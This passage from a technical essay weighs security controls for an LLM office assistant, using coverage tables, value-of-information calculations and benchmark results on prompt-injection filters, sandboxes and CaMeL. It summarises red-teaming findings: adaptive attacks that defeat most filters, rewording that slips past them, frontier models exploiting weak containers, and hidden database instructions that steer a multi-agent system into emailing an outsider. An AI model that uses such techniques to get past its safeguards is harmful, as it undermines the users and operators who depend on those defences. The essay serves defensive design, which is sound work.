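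It would probably be a mistake to follow that result. Filters miss some injections, and without privilege separation nothing would then stop the assistant from sending the mail. The calculation produces the swap because the table rates the filter and privilege separation as equal cover against injected instructions. The case for memory-write rules is sounder, since no other preventive control in the table acts on distorted answers, but it is uncertain how well they work. Chu lists enforcing constraints on an agent's memory as a separate class of defence, and notes that nobody has empirically tested it, among other defences, against one of the survey's four timing classes of attack, because no benchmark for those attacks exists.

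### The precedent in conventional security

Researchers have built far larger tables for ordinary computer systems. They usually take the rows from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional networks and the counterpart of ATLAS. Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, used a CTID table with 188 ATT&CK techniques and 298 controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue. Only 101 of the controls acted on any technique. Fifty-three techniques had no control that acted on them, and many of these involve an attacker looking around a system or preparing an attack elsewhere. A group of 20 controls covered 134 of the other 135 techniques.

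Rahman and Williams found the 20 controls by clustering, not by solving a set-cover problem. They scored each control on six measures, including how many techniques it acts on and how many alternatives exist. A clustering algorithm then put controls with similar scores together, producing one group of 20 and another of 81.

Their figures show that 20 controls are more than necessary. System monitoring alone acts on 120 of the 135 techniques. Each of the other 15 has at least one control, so at most 16 controls are needed to cover all 135. The minimum is probably well below 16, since one control may cover several of those 15 techniques.

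But the result depends on what counts as coverage. Rahman and Williams count a control if it helps to detect an attack or recover from it, so system monitoring gets full credit for all 120 techniques, whereas the office assistant's team gives it none. The next broadest control, "configuration settings", acts on 111 techniques but is very vague. The table is also so densely marked that many different small sets would cover most of its rows. Among techniques with any control, the median has 13, and even the 81 lower-scoring controls together cover 111 techniques.

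The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2021) reached a similar result with its own catalogue of 18 controls, divided into 153 safeguards. Its Community Defense Model links the safeguards to ATT&CK's techniques and sub-techniques. CIS credits a basic group of safeguards with defending against 74% of these techniques and sub-techniques, and the full 153 with 86%. For techniques used in the five most common types of attack, the figures are 77% and 91%. CIS chose the basic group because it is cheap and easy to adopt, so it isn't a smallest covering set either. Even so, the remaining safeguards add only 12 percentage points across ATT&CK as a whole.

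In the first version of the CIS model, from 2020, the controls covered about 83% of ATT&CK techniques, according to Security Magazine. For the second version, CIS extended the mapping to sub-techniques, and the figure was 86%. CIS counts detection as defence too. The similar totals don't show that the extra detail made no difference, because CIS also changed which techniques it counted, and the best safeguards for particular rows can change while the total stays level. CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), the announcement of a June webinar, describes a third version due in 2026 that adds when in an attack each safeguard acts.

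*Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025), which Williams also worked on, comes closest to a replication. It analysed 106 reports on three attacks that reached their victims through widely used software. In SolarWinds, attackers tampered with a company's build system. In Log4j, attackers exploited an accidental flaw in a free logging library. In XZ Utils, someone spent years gaining the trust of a volunteer maintainer and then added a backdoor. The attacks used 114 techniques between them, but only 12 appeared in all three. Of the 37 defensive tasks that acted on any of these techniques, 27 were useful against all three attacks.

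The three attacks differed in most of their details, but the lists of useful defences were largely the same. This overlap is better evidence for the claim that detail stops mattering than any of the coverage percentages. An organisation that had studied only SolarWinds would have found all 37 tasks, because every task that helped against the other two attacks also helped against SolarWinds.

In the same study, Hamer and colleagues linked techniques to tasks in four ways: through chains of existing mappings, with a language model, through MITRE's own list of mitigations, and from the incident reports. The four methods produced 4,366 different links, but only 235 of those came from at least three methods. A team that relied on one method could have ended up with a very different table and a different smallest set. The columns were also incomplete, because all ten security frameworks that the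 study drew on lacked three useful tasks. One of them, automated scanning of development and production environments, ranked fifth among all the tasks once the researchers added it.

Newer tables are available for repeating the exercise. In January, CTID (2026) published more than 900 links between ATT&CK and a catalogue of cloud computing controls.

### Partial effect

Rahman and Williams point out that CTID's mapping doesn't show whether a control stops a technique fully or only in part. The office assistant's table distinguishes "prevents" from "limits", but the set-cover calculation counts them the same way. Both controls in the pair it selects only limit harm. If the team counted only "prevents", it would need the filter, signed tools and memory-write rules, and unsafe code and runaway use would still be uncovered.

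A small experiment with LLM defences shows how badly a yes-or-no mark can mislead. For *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) built four simple servers that imitate LLM applications, gave each different defences, and used a scanner to attack them with 17 kinds of probe from five OWASP categories. One server had only usage controls: a cap on output length, a list of permitted models and a limit on requests per second. Maiorano designed it to let jailbreaks through, yet the scanner found no successful attacks on it in four of the five categories, including jailbreaks and leaks of sensitive information. It found no leaks because the request limit cut off the series of probes before the one that would have extracted the secret.

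The fifth category, excessive agency, was clear only on the server with every defence, which included a login for the list of tools. A set-cover calculation on these results would choose the usage controls and the tool login. It would leave out the filter for jailbreak phrases and the control that removes passwords from replies, although Maiorano included those specifically for jailbreaks and leaks. An attacker who sent requests more slowly could presumably get past the rate limit. Rewording the attacks with a language model reduced the share that the filter blocked by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 for attempts to extract the system prompt.

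### Joint need

Set cover assumes that one control is enough for each threat. In the table that Rahman and Williams used, the technique with the most controls is the theft of poorly protected passwords and keys, with 35. This is one of the easiest rows to cover in a set-cover calculation, since any of the 35 will do. But Rahman and Williams interpret the large number as a sign that no single control stops the attack and that an organisation may need several together.

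A team can build this into the calculation by requiring at least two marks in each row instead of one. The office assistant would then need all five controls, and unsafe code and runaway use would still have only one each. A second mark adds little when both controls are filters that miss the same attacks. A login check and a permission check may each be useless without the other. If two controls work only in combination, it is more accurate to give the combination its own column.

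*A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (Léveillé and Jaskolka, 2025) accounts for such dependencies. It first generates only the combinations of controls that make sense together, then treats the choice as a game in which the defender picks a combination within a budget, the attacker picks an attack, and one side's gain is the other's loss. This is more realistic than set cover, but a team would still need to know how well each combination works.

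### Cost

Rahman and Williams's measures leave out cost, staff time and implementation work. An organisation may be unable to afford full coverage, and CTID's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* calls defending against every technique "simply not practical". It offers a way to rank techniques by how common they are, whether they are choke points for many attacks, and whether defenders can do anything about them.

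When the time for building controls is fixed, the goal is to cover as much of the table as possible in that time, rather than to cover every threat in the least time. If the office assistant's team had only eight weeks, it could build the sandbox, the filter and signed tools, and cover four of the original five threats. With 12 weeks, it would do better to build privilege separation and the sandbox. A team that spent the first eight weeks before learning that it had four more would not have enough time left for privilege separation. It should therefore settle how much time it has before it starts building controls one at a time.

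*Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice as a knapsack problem, in which the planner selects the mitigations with the highest total value that fit the budget. A mitigation's value depends on how likely it is to work, how much it contributes along the predicted attack paths, and how often it appears on them. This accounts for partial effect and cost, but a knapsack problem adds up the value of each item separately, so two mitigations that stop the same attack both get full credit even if the second adds nothing.

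## Testing whether more detail would change the choice

Set cover shows whether splitting a threat could change the cheapest set of controls, but not how likely a change is or how much the team would gain from it. Decision analysts account for both with the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a choice.

### The value of learning before choosing

Ronald Howard, an American decision analyst, set out the idea in 1966. He imagined a company bidding for a construction contract and asked how much it should pay to learn its competitors' lowest bid in advance. The knowledge is worth something only because the company might then make a different bid.

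The value of perfect information is

E[max over a of u(a, θ)] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

Here a is an action the team could take, such as buying a filter, and θ (theta) is what the team doesn't know, such as the mix of attacks it will face. The utility u(a, θ) measures how good the result is if the team takes action a and the truth is θ. When only money matters, utility is minus the total cost. E means the average over all values of θ, weighted by how probable the team thinks each one is.

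In the first term, the team learns θ before choosing, so it takes the best action for each value of θ, and the formula then averages the results. In the second term, the team must choose without knowing θ, so it takes the action with the best average result.

Real analysis rarely reveals θ exactly. It produces a finding z, such as a test result, which makes some values of θ more probable and others less. The value of this imperfect information is

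E[max over a of E[u(a, θ) | z]] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

The inner average, marked "| z", uses the team's probabilities after it has seen z. The outer average covers all the findings the team might get. Lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, state that the value is never negative and never exceeds the value of perfect information.

That upper limit can be misleading if it includes things nobody could find out. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) separates randomness, which no study can remove, from gaps in knowledge, which research could fill. In its example, an engineer chooses among three systems that protect against an uncertain load. Knowing everything, including the largest load that will ever occur, would be worth €2.3 million, but knowing only what research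 could reveal would be worth €0.92 million. For an LLM system, the date of the next attack is random in this sense, while the share of attacks that a filter can recognise is mostly a gap in knowledge.

### A filter or privilege separation

In the office assistant's coverage table, the filter and privilege separation counted equally against injected instructions. Assigning numbers to them shows when more detail about the attacks would change the choice of defences. All amounts here are invented for illustration and given in thousands of dollars a year.

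Without controls, the expected loss is 400. The budget is 60. Privilege separation costs 60 and stops 80% of the loss, so the total cost is 60 + 80 = 140. The filter costs 20 and stops 90% of the loss from familiar attacks but only 10% of the loss from novel ones. If q is the share of the expected loss that comes from familiar attacks, the loss that gets past the filter is

400 × (0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)) = 360 − 320q

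Adding the price of the filter makes the total 380 − 320q. The team can't afford both controls, and the filter is cheaper only if q is above 0.75.

| Familiar share q | Total cost with privilege separation | Total cost with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 | 284 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 220 |
| 0.6 | 140 | 188 |
| 0.9 | 140 | 92 |

If the team is sure that q is either 0.3 or 0.6, it gains nothing by finding out which. The answer would change the estimated cost of the filter by 96, but the team would buy privilege separation either way.

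Now suppose q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. At the average of 0.7, the filter would cost 156, so without further analysis the team would choose privilege separation, which costs 140. If it could learn q first, it would keep privilege separation at 0.5 and switch to the filter at 0.9, where the filter costs 92. Its expected cost would then be 116, the average of 140 and 92, so learning q is worth 24.

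A review of past attack attempts might give only an uncertain estimate of q. If the review gives the right value 80% of the time, a result of 0.9 leaves the team 80% sure that q is 0.9. The filter's expected cost is then 117.6, so the team switches to it. Half of all reviews would give that result and save 22.4, so the review is worth 11.2. If the review is right only 60% of the time, the filter's expected cost after the same result is 143.2. The team would then stay with privilege separation whatever the result, so the review would be worth nothing.

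Some details affect the remaining risk but not the choice of defence. Suppose the team again thinks q is 0.3 or 0.6, but now thinks the expected loss without controls could be 200 or 600. Privilege separation is cheaper in all four combinations, but the remaining expected loss is 40 if the loss without controls is 200, and 120 if it is 600. That difference could affect whether the team runs the assistant at all.

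### When the value is zero

Security Decision Science's *Value of Information for Security Decisions*, a tutorial with worked simulations, describes three situations in which information has no value. One option may be best in every plausible state, as when q is 0.3 or 0.6. What the analysis measures may not affect the choice. For example, learning how many injections arrive by email and how many by web page doesn't help if both controls handle the two routes equally well. Or the team may already be so sure that no finding could change its mind. The findings of a review that is right only 60% of the time are also too weak to change the choice.

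The tutorial applies this to a penetration test, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company can buy full data-loss prevention software for $300,000, buy a more limited version for $120,000, or accept the risk of data theft. If the chance of theft is 8% a year, accepting the risk has the lowest expected cost, at about $122,000. The simulated test flags 75% of the cases in which a theft would occur and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. The test is worth about $26,000, because a bad result would lead the company to buy the full software. If the chance of theft is 2%, the test is worth nothing, because a bad result would not justify buying either version.

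The tutorial introduces the question with a $50,000 test, which would be too expensive in both cases. Even $26,000 probably overstates what a test is worth, because the simulation links the test result to whether a theft happens that year. A real test can find weaknesses but can't show whether anyone will exploit them.

### A stopping test

Before splitting a threat further, a team can go through four steps:

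1. Name a finding that would change the choice of controls. If nobody can name one, stop.
2. Estimate the probability of getting that finding.
3. Multiply the probability by the amount that changing the choice would save.
4. Compare the result with the cost of looking, and stop if looking costs more.

In Security Decision Science, the first step is to ask, before any assessment, "What would I do differently if the result were X vs Y?"

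If q is either 0.5 or 0.9, the finding that would change the choice is that familiar attacks cause more than 75% of the expected loss. This finding has a probability of one half, and switching defences would then save 48, so the expected saving is 24, as before. An analysis costing 10 would be worth doing, but one costing 30 would be worth doing only if the choice will stand for more than a year and q is likely to stay the same.

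The cost of further analysis includes any delay in adding defences. Running the assistant with no controls costs 400 a year, compared with 140 with privilege separation, so each month without controls costs about 22 extra. A one-month delay would cancel nearly all of the analysis's first-year benefit. The team could avoid most of this cost by running the filter in the meantime. With q at its average of 0.7, the filter costs only 16 a year more than privilege separation, or a little over 1 a month.

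Good probabilities may be hard to get. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017) lists the lack of methods for finding accurate risk values among the obstacles to choosing security investments well. But the team can calculate the break-even point without knowing how likely each value of q is, and then only has to judge whether q could plausibly be above 0.75.

But the break-even point does depend on how well the controls work. If privilege separation stopped 60% of the loss instead of 80%, its total cost would be 220, and the filter would be the better choice whenever q was above 0.5. Testing the controls for a day could easily be more useful than spending that time splitting the threats.

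### Learning more without changing the choice

Straub and colleagues applied these methods to two real engineering problems. One was choosing among three possible sites for a nuclear waste repository in Switzerland. They compared the sites by the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. At all three sites, that probability depends strongly on how fast the rock is rising, but the same site had the lowest probability at every rate. Learning the rate therefore had zero value for this choice, as did learning any other uncertain input to the model. Further geological work could improve the risk estimate but would not change the choice of site. The exercise considered only erosion, one of 13 criteria, and did not follow the actual selection procedure.

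Their other case was a hypothetical decision about whether to build one flood basin on the Danube, with an expected net benefit of €6.8 million. Of the three unknowns they report in detail, the main one was indirect damage, which accounted for about a third of the variance in the estimated benefit. Knowing it perfectly would be worth €215,000, while knowing the exact height of the dikes would be worth about €200. Straub and colleagues then lowered the discount rate from 2% to 1%, which gives more weight to future benefits. The expected net benefit rose to €27.7 million, and the value of learning about indirect damage fell to practically zero. Indirect damage still accounted for a third of the variance, but the basin was now so clearly worth building that no plausible damage figure would change the decision.

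These cases support the claim that more detail can stop changing a choice while still changing the risk estimate. They also show that when this happens depends on how close the options are. Straub and colleagues found that learning about the flood model was most valuable when building and not building were about equally good. A team choosing between two controls with similar total costs therefore has more reason to keep analysing than a team with a clear favourite.

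*Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, *Risk Analysis*, 2017) makes a related distinction for safety decisions. Engineers often rank the parts of a system by importance measures, such as how much the total risk would rise if a part failed or fall if it never failed. These measures don't show whether the part could change a decision to accept or reject the design. Borgonovo and Cillo combine them with the acceptable level of risk to obtain a "decision worth", which is zero for any event that could not change the decision.

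They tested this on a model of a loss-of-coolant accident at the Advanced Test Reactor in the United States. The model has 48 basic events, such as pump and valve failures. When they set the acceptable risk below the estimated risk, so that a regulator would reject the design, only the failure of the third pump had any decision worth. Improving that pump would reverse the rejection only if engineers could make it perfectly reliable. Other events that ranked as important for risk had no effect on the decision.

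With a stricter limit, set at a tenth of the estimated risk, no single event could reverse the rejection, but a group of ten could. A team that applied the stopping test to one event at a time would have wrongly concluded that nothing could change the result.

The same thing can happen with the office assistant. Suppose half of the expected loss comes from email and half from web pages. In each half, the familiar share is either 0.2 or 0.9, with equal probability and independently of the other half. If the team learns that the email share is 0.9, the expected overall share rises to 0.725, which is still below 0.75. Studying email alone is therefore worth nothing, and so is studying web pages alone. Studying both is worth 12, because there is a one-in-four chance that both shares are 0.9, in which case the filter would save 48.

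To guard against this, the team can first estimate the value of learning everything that an analysis could reveal. No part of the analysis can be worth more than that. If the total is less than the cost of the cheapest useful study, the team can stop without examining each split. If it is more, the team needs to consider combinations of splits as well as single ones.

### The price of uncertainty in security games

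*The Price of Uncertainty in Security Games* (Grossklags, Johnson and Christin, 2009) measures what a defender loses by knowing less about the threats in a network. In its model, each user can pay for protection, pay for measures that limit the damage (such as backups), or do nothing. One expert user understands that each user's security depends on what the others do, while the rest consider only their own risk.

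Each user has a randomly chosen probability of being attacked. In one version of the game, the expert knows all these probabilities and can work out what the naive users will do. In the other, she knows only her own. The price of uncertainty is the largest difference between her expected results in the two versions, across all possible costs of protection and damage-limiting measures.

In the "best shot" game, one protected user is enough to protect everyone. With N users and a potential loss of L, the price of uncertainty is

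2L × (N − 1)^(N − 1) / (N + 1)^(N + 1)

This is about 7.4% of the potential loss for two users and 0.3% for ten. In a large network, somebody else will probably provide the protection unless it is so expensive that the expert would gain little by buying it herself.

Grossklags and colleagues found that the price was at most 20% of the potential loss in the three games they studied, which they describe as relatively low. It may not seem low to a small team, since 20% of a $400,000 potential loss would be $80,000, more than the whole budget in the filter example.

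The price of uncertainty doesn't always fall as the network grows, either. In the game Grossklags and Johnson describe in *Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, an attacker can find the least protected point and get in there, and the price, measured in money, stays about the same however many users there are. An agent that reads email, web pages and tool descriptions is probably closer to this case than to best shot, because one unguarded route may be enough for an attacker.

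These percentages don't apply directly to threat lists, because the expert in the games is uncertain about how likely other users are to face an attack, not about which techniques attackers will use. A more useful result is that naive users did much worse than the expert in networks of any size, because they misunderstood how their security depended on others. For the office assistant's team, the equivalent mistake would be not knowing that tool descriptions bypass the filter. Learning this would probably help the team more than learning the exact share of attacks that use tool descriptions.

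Grossklags and colleagues also warn against measuring the value of information as a ratio of costs, because the ratio can be very large even when both costs are negligible. They suggest that such figures might be useful mainly in marketing. If security costs were tiny to begin with, a claim that threat analysis halves them is no reason to buy the analysis.

### Threats nobody has listed

The value-of-information formulas average over the possibilities the team has thought of. A threat nobody has imagined is left out of the calculation, so looking for it appears to be worth nothing. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* points out that new threats can change the level of risk, so that an organisation's latest investment is no longer the best one.

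The office assistant's team had this problem with poisoned memory. Until someone thought of memory entries that only distort answers, nobody could have named a finding that would change the choice of controls, so the team would have stopped at the first step.

This is a serious weakness, and better probabilities would not fix it. The test can help a team decide whether to split a known threat when it understands roughly what the parts might be, but it is a poor way to decide whether to search for missing threats. A team could set aside a fixed amount of time for that search, and perhaps assign it to someone who didn't build the table.

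The team can also favour controls that don't depend on recognising an attack. In the filter example, an unlisted attack would probably count as novel, so the more likely such attacks are, the stronger the case for privilege separation. Privilege separation helps only if the attack needs an action it restricts, so it doesn't stop an attack that only distorts the model's answer.

### Attackers who respond

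In the filter example, q describes attackers before the team chooses a control. Once the filter is in place, some attackers will try something else. Suppose the team learns that q is 0.9 and buys the filter, expecting a total cost of 92. If novel attacks then replace one in six of the familiar ones, weighted by loss, q falls to 0.75 and the filter loses its advantage over privilege separation. If they replace half, q falls to 0.45 and the total cost rises to 236.

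If the team expects more than one in six attackers to change techniques, it should choose privilege separation even when the measured q is 0.9, so learning q has no value. Adaptation can therefore make it less useful to study attackers' current techniques in detail and more useful to know how easily they can switch.

The rule that the value of information is never negative is less reliable when attackers can adapt. Grossklags and colleagues note that the rule holds in their games because the naive users do not change their behaviour in response to what the expert knows. An attacker might change theirs, because if they can see that the team has studied one kind of attack and tuned its defences to it, another kind becomes more attractive. Grossklags and colleagues also describe a model by Cavusoglu and others in which a company usually earns more if it assumes that attackers will respond to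 its defences than if it treats the probability of attack as fixed.

The stopping test therefore uses the value of q that the team expects after it installs each control. A team that can't estimate that value could at least work out how much switching would reverse the choice, as in the one-in-six calculation.

### Budgets that allow several controls

In the filter example, the team must choose a single control, but many organisations can afford several. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015), for instance, models a security manager at a small or medium-sized company who has to divide a limited budget among controls.

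If the office assistant's budget rose from 60 to 80, the team could buy both controls. If privilege separation still stops 80% of whatever gets past the filter, the total cost of the two together is 152 − 64q. Privilege separation alone is cheapest when q is below about 0.19, the filter alone is cheapest when q is above about 0.89, and having both is cheapest in between.

If q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the value of learning q falls from 24 to 1.2, even though there are now two break-even points instead of one. Without the information, the team would buy both controls at an expected cost of 107.2. If it learned that q was 0.9, it would drop privilege separation, but this would reduce the cost only from 94.4 to 92.

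A larger budget won't always have this effect. If there are many controls and the team can't afford them all, it has many combinations to compare, and a finding about one threat could free money for a control against another. The team therefore has to apply the test to whole combinations that it can afford. The calculation also assumes that the two controls fail independently. If the filter and privilege separation miss the same attacks, buying both adds much less protection than calculated.

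### Findings that become useful later

Even if a more detailed analysis wouldn't change which controls are chosen now, it could still be worth doing because its findings might affect a later decision, such as how to configure a filter.

Waiting can also be useful if a control is hard to reverse. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises research that treats security spending as an option, which a company can use now or keep for later. The more uncertain the company is, the more it gains by waiting. Sharing information reduces the uncertainty, so the company invests sooner. On this view, threat analysis can be useful even if it confirms the original choice, because it lets the team act sooner.

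The argument for waiting for more detailed analysis is strongest for defences such as privilege separation, which may require a team to redesign its system. It is weaker for a filter, which the team can usually remove. In both cases the team must weigh the benefit of waiting against the losses that occur while it waits.

The formulas can include later decisions, but the calculation quickly becomes complicated because each decision affects what the team can learn and do next. Straub and colleagues leave such sequences for future work and suggest analysing a simpler single decision instead. For the office assistant, that could mean running the stopping test separately for the next filter update or the next budget. The team should add up the value only across decisions it expects to make. Findings about attack techniques also go out of date, so if the later decision is a year away, it may take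 less work to do the analysis then.

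## Checking whether a control works on all the threats assigned to it

The marks in a coverage table don't show how often a control succeeds, and the previous section's comparison of a filter with privilege separation used invented success rates. Researchers have measured real rates for many defences, mostly against prompt injection. Their results also help show whether a control works about equally well on every version of a threat. If it doesn't, a more detailed list of threats can still change the choice of defences.

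Many of these experiments use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that simulates an agent at work. It has 70 tools and 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: an office workspace, Slack messaging, banking and travel. Researchers plant instructions in the content the agent reads. They then measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and task completion, which is the share of ordinary tasks the agent still finishes with the defence on. Both measures are needed because a defence that blocked everything would reduce the attack success rate to zero but leave the agent unable to finish any tasks.

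### Filters against attackers who adapt

A fixed attack uses the same text against every defence, while an adaptive attacker sees the result of each attempt and changes the next one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 12 published defences, using automated attackers and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

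Four of the 12 defences were filters. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. An automated test may therefore understate what skilled people can do.

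These are worst-case figures. The automated attacker could see each filter's confidence score and had plenty of computing power, because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The figures therefore don't mean that 90% of the attacks a company actually faces would get past its filter. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

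*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences in three of AgentDojo's four settings. The attacker was weaker, learning only how many attempts had succeeded and having six rounds to improve. The table gives some of the results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and rather old OpenAI model.

| Defence | Type | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success |
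|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Progent | Limits on tool use | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Limits on tool use | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Separate planner and reader | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

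PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but only about half of what an adaptive attacker could achieve with no defence in place. It also made the agent much less useful, because it removed harmless text that the agent needed. PromptGuard barely interfered with ordinary work, but it barely stopped attacks either. (Some adaptive rates are lower than the fixed ones because Ma and colleagues did not let the adaptive attacker reuse the fixed attacks.)

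With the PIGuard filter in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 0.8% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's rate was only 1.8% with no defence, so its low rate was mostly due to the model rather than the filter. A buyer can't learn much from a supplier's figure for a filter without knowing which model the supplier tested it with.

Filters also helped in other 2026 studies, but by very different amounts. In *CounterSteer* (2026), PIGuard cut adaptive attack success from 67.3% to 16.6% on one model and from 73.0% to 36.0% on another. PromptGuard-2 cut it only from 67.3% to 52.7% on the first model and made almost no difference on a third. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. On a small open model, Qwen3-4B,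 the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive ones 41.8%. The gap was smaller on a Llama model, at 11.5 percentage points.

### Where filters do better and worse

The rates behind these averages vary widely between kinds of work. On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in 56.3% of banking cases, 15.2% of Slack cases and 8.6% of travel cases. *CounterSteer* reports a similar pattern for PIGuard on Qwen3-30B, where the rate was 77.1% in banking and 36.0% on average.

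Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left for outside content to decide. In some, the user specifies the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one given in the request. In others, the user names the action but leaves a detail to a document, as in "pay the bill in this file". In a few, the user leaves the action itself open, for example by telling the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded in 17.3%, 31.1% and 54.2% of cases, respectively. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but success rates against the other two strong filters rose in the same order.

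This is probably because PIGuard looks for text that reads like an instruction. If the user has asked the agent to base its actions on a document, an attacker can write something that looks like ordinary data and still changes what the agent does.

The filter's failure rate tripled between these two cases, which differ in the user's request rather than the attacker's technique. A team could therefore split indirect prompt injection into 20 techniques and still miss the difference.

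Filters can do very well on narrower jobs. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against attempts to make a model disclose protected information. A filter on the model's output allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect the information eventually failed, although the strongest lasted for 247 to 277 rounds of attack. Checking output for a known secret is presumably much easier than recognising every text that might mislead an agent.

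*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared a guard model (a separate model that judges whether text is harmful) with six other safeguards against jailbreaks. The guard model reduced attack success from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six made no clear difference.

A filter's effect therefore varies with the type of threat, and a more detailed threat list can change the decision to use one. A team that splits "data leaks" into leaks of known secrets and all other leaks might reasonably buy an output filter for the known secrets.

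### Sandboxes

There is much less evidence on sandboxes. Only 3.5% of the 85 papers reviewed in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* are about the security of code execution. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers on the boundary between agents and the machines they run on, and found that researchers had almost never compared isolation with access control on a shared benchmark. There is therefore no equivalent of the table above for sandboxes.

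Developers report good results for their own designs. IsolateGPT keeps an agent's apps apart, so that a compromised app can't simply take data from another, and it adds less than 30% overhead to most of the queries its developers tested. Another design groups an agent's actions into steps that the system can undo. Its developers reported that it intercepted every high-risk command in their tests and that every rollback succeeded.

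Results are worse when someone looks for a way out. SandboxEscapeBench gives models containers with deliberate weaknesses, such as excessive privileges or flaws in the operating system's kernel, and capable frontier models can find and exploit these weaknesses. A team therefore shouldn't count on an agent failing to notice one, although the benchmark doesn't show that a properly configured container has such a weakness. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, competitors demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded jailbreaks that did not cross a security boundary.

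Some products rely on a denylist, a list of commands the agent may not run. A project called ShellSieve tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A denylist shares the main weakness of text filters, since it can only block what its author thought of.

A true sandbox works the same way whether the harmful code came from a web page, a poisoned memory or the model's own mistake. Its effect depends on which files, networks and passwords the code can reach, and on whether the boundary has a flaw. Splitting "unsafe code" by how the attacker got it to run is therefore unlikely to change the decision to use a sandbox, but splitting it by where the damage happens might. For example, a sandbox can't help with a subtle bug that runs harmlessly inside it but causes damage after the user copies the code into a real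 product. This case is plausible, because agents in the RedCode benchmark were less likely to reject subtly buggy code than risky operating system commands.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The best-known design for privilege separation in agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It develops Simon Willison's dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and uses tools while another reads untrusted text and has no tools.

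Suppose a user asks the office assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to the accountant. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the email, have it summarised, send the summary to the accountant.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It stores the email under a name that the planning model can refer to without reading the text.
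3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary. It can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its origin and who may see it. Anything derived from that data keeps the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the security policy. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

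If the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other mail, it may cause the quarantined model to write something strange in the summary. But the program has no step that forwards other mail, and nothing in the email can add one.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. The guarantee doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, so it should hold against attackers who adapt. In Ma and colleagues' tests on five models, adaptive attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time.

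CaMeL needs the labels and the policy because the plan alone doesn't keep data private. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of several defences, describes an agent without labels. An injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, and the agent sends the reply exactly as planned. Labels can block this leak but may miss an indirect one. If the program branches on whether a private value is 1, the branch it takes can reveal that value even though no labelled data leaves the system.

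A system of several agents can also lose the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one with a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each running CaMeL without any data policies. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Instructions hidden in the database then made the messaging agent plan an extra email to an outsider. Giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data prevented this. On the team's multi-agent version of AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels.

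### What CaMeL costs

*AgentDojo* tasks become harder for an agent that must plan before it reads anything. Ma and colleagues measured task completion with no attack under way:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% |
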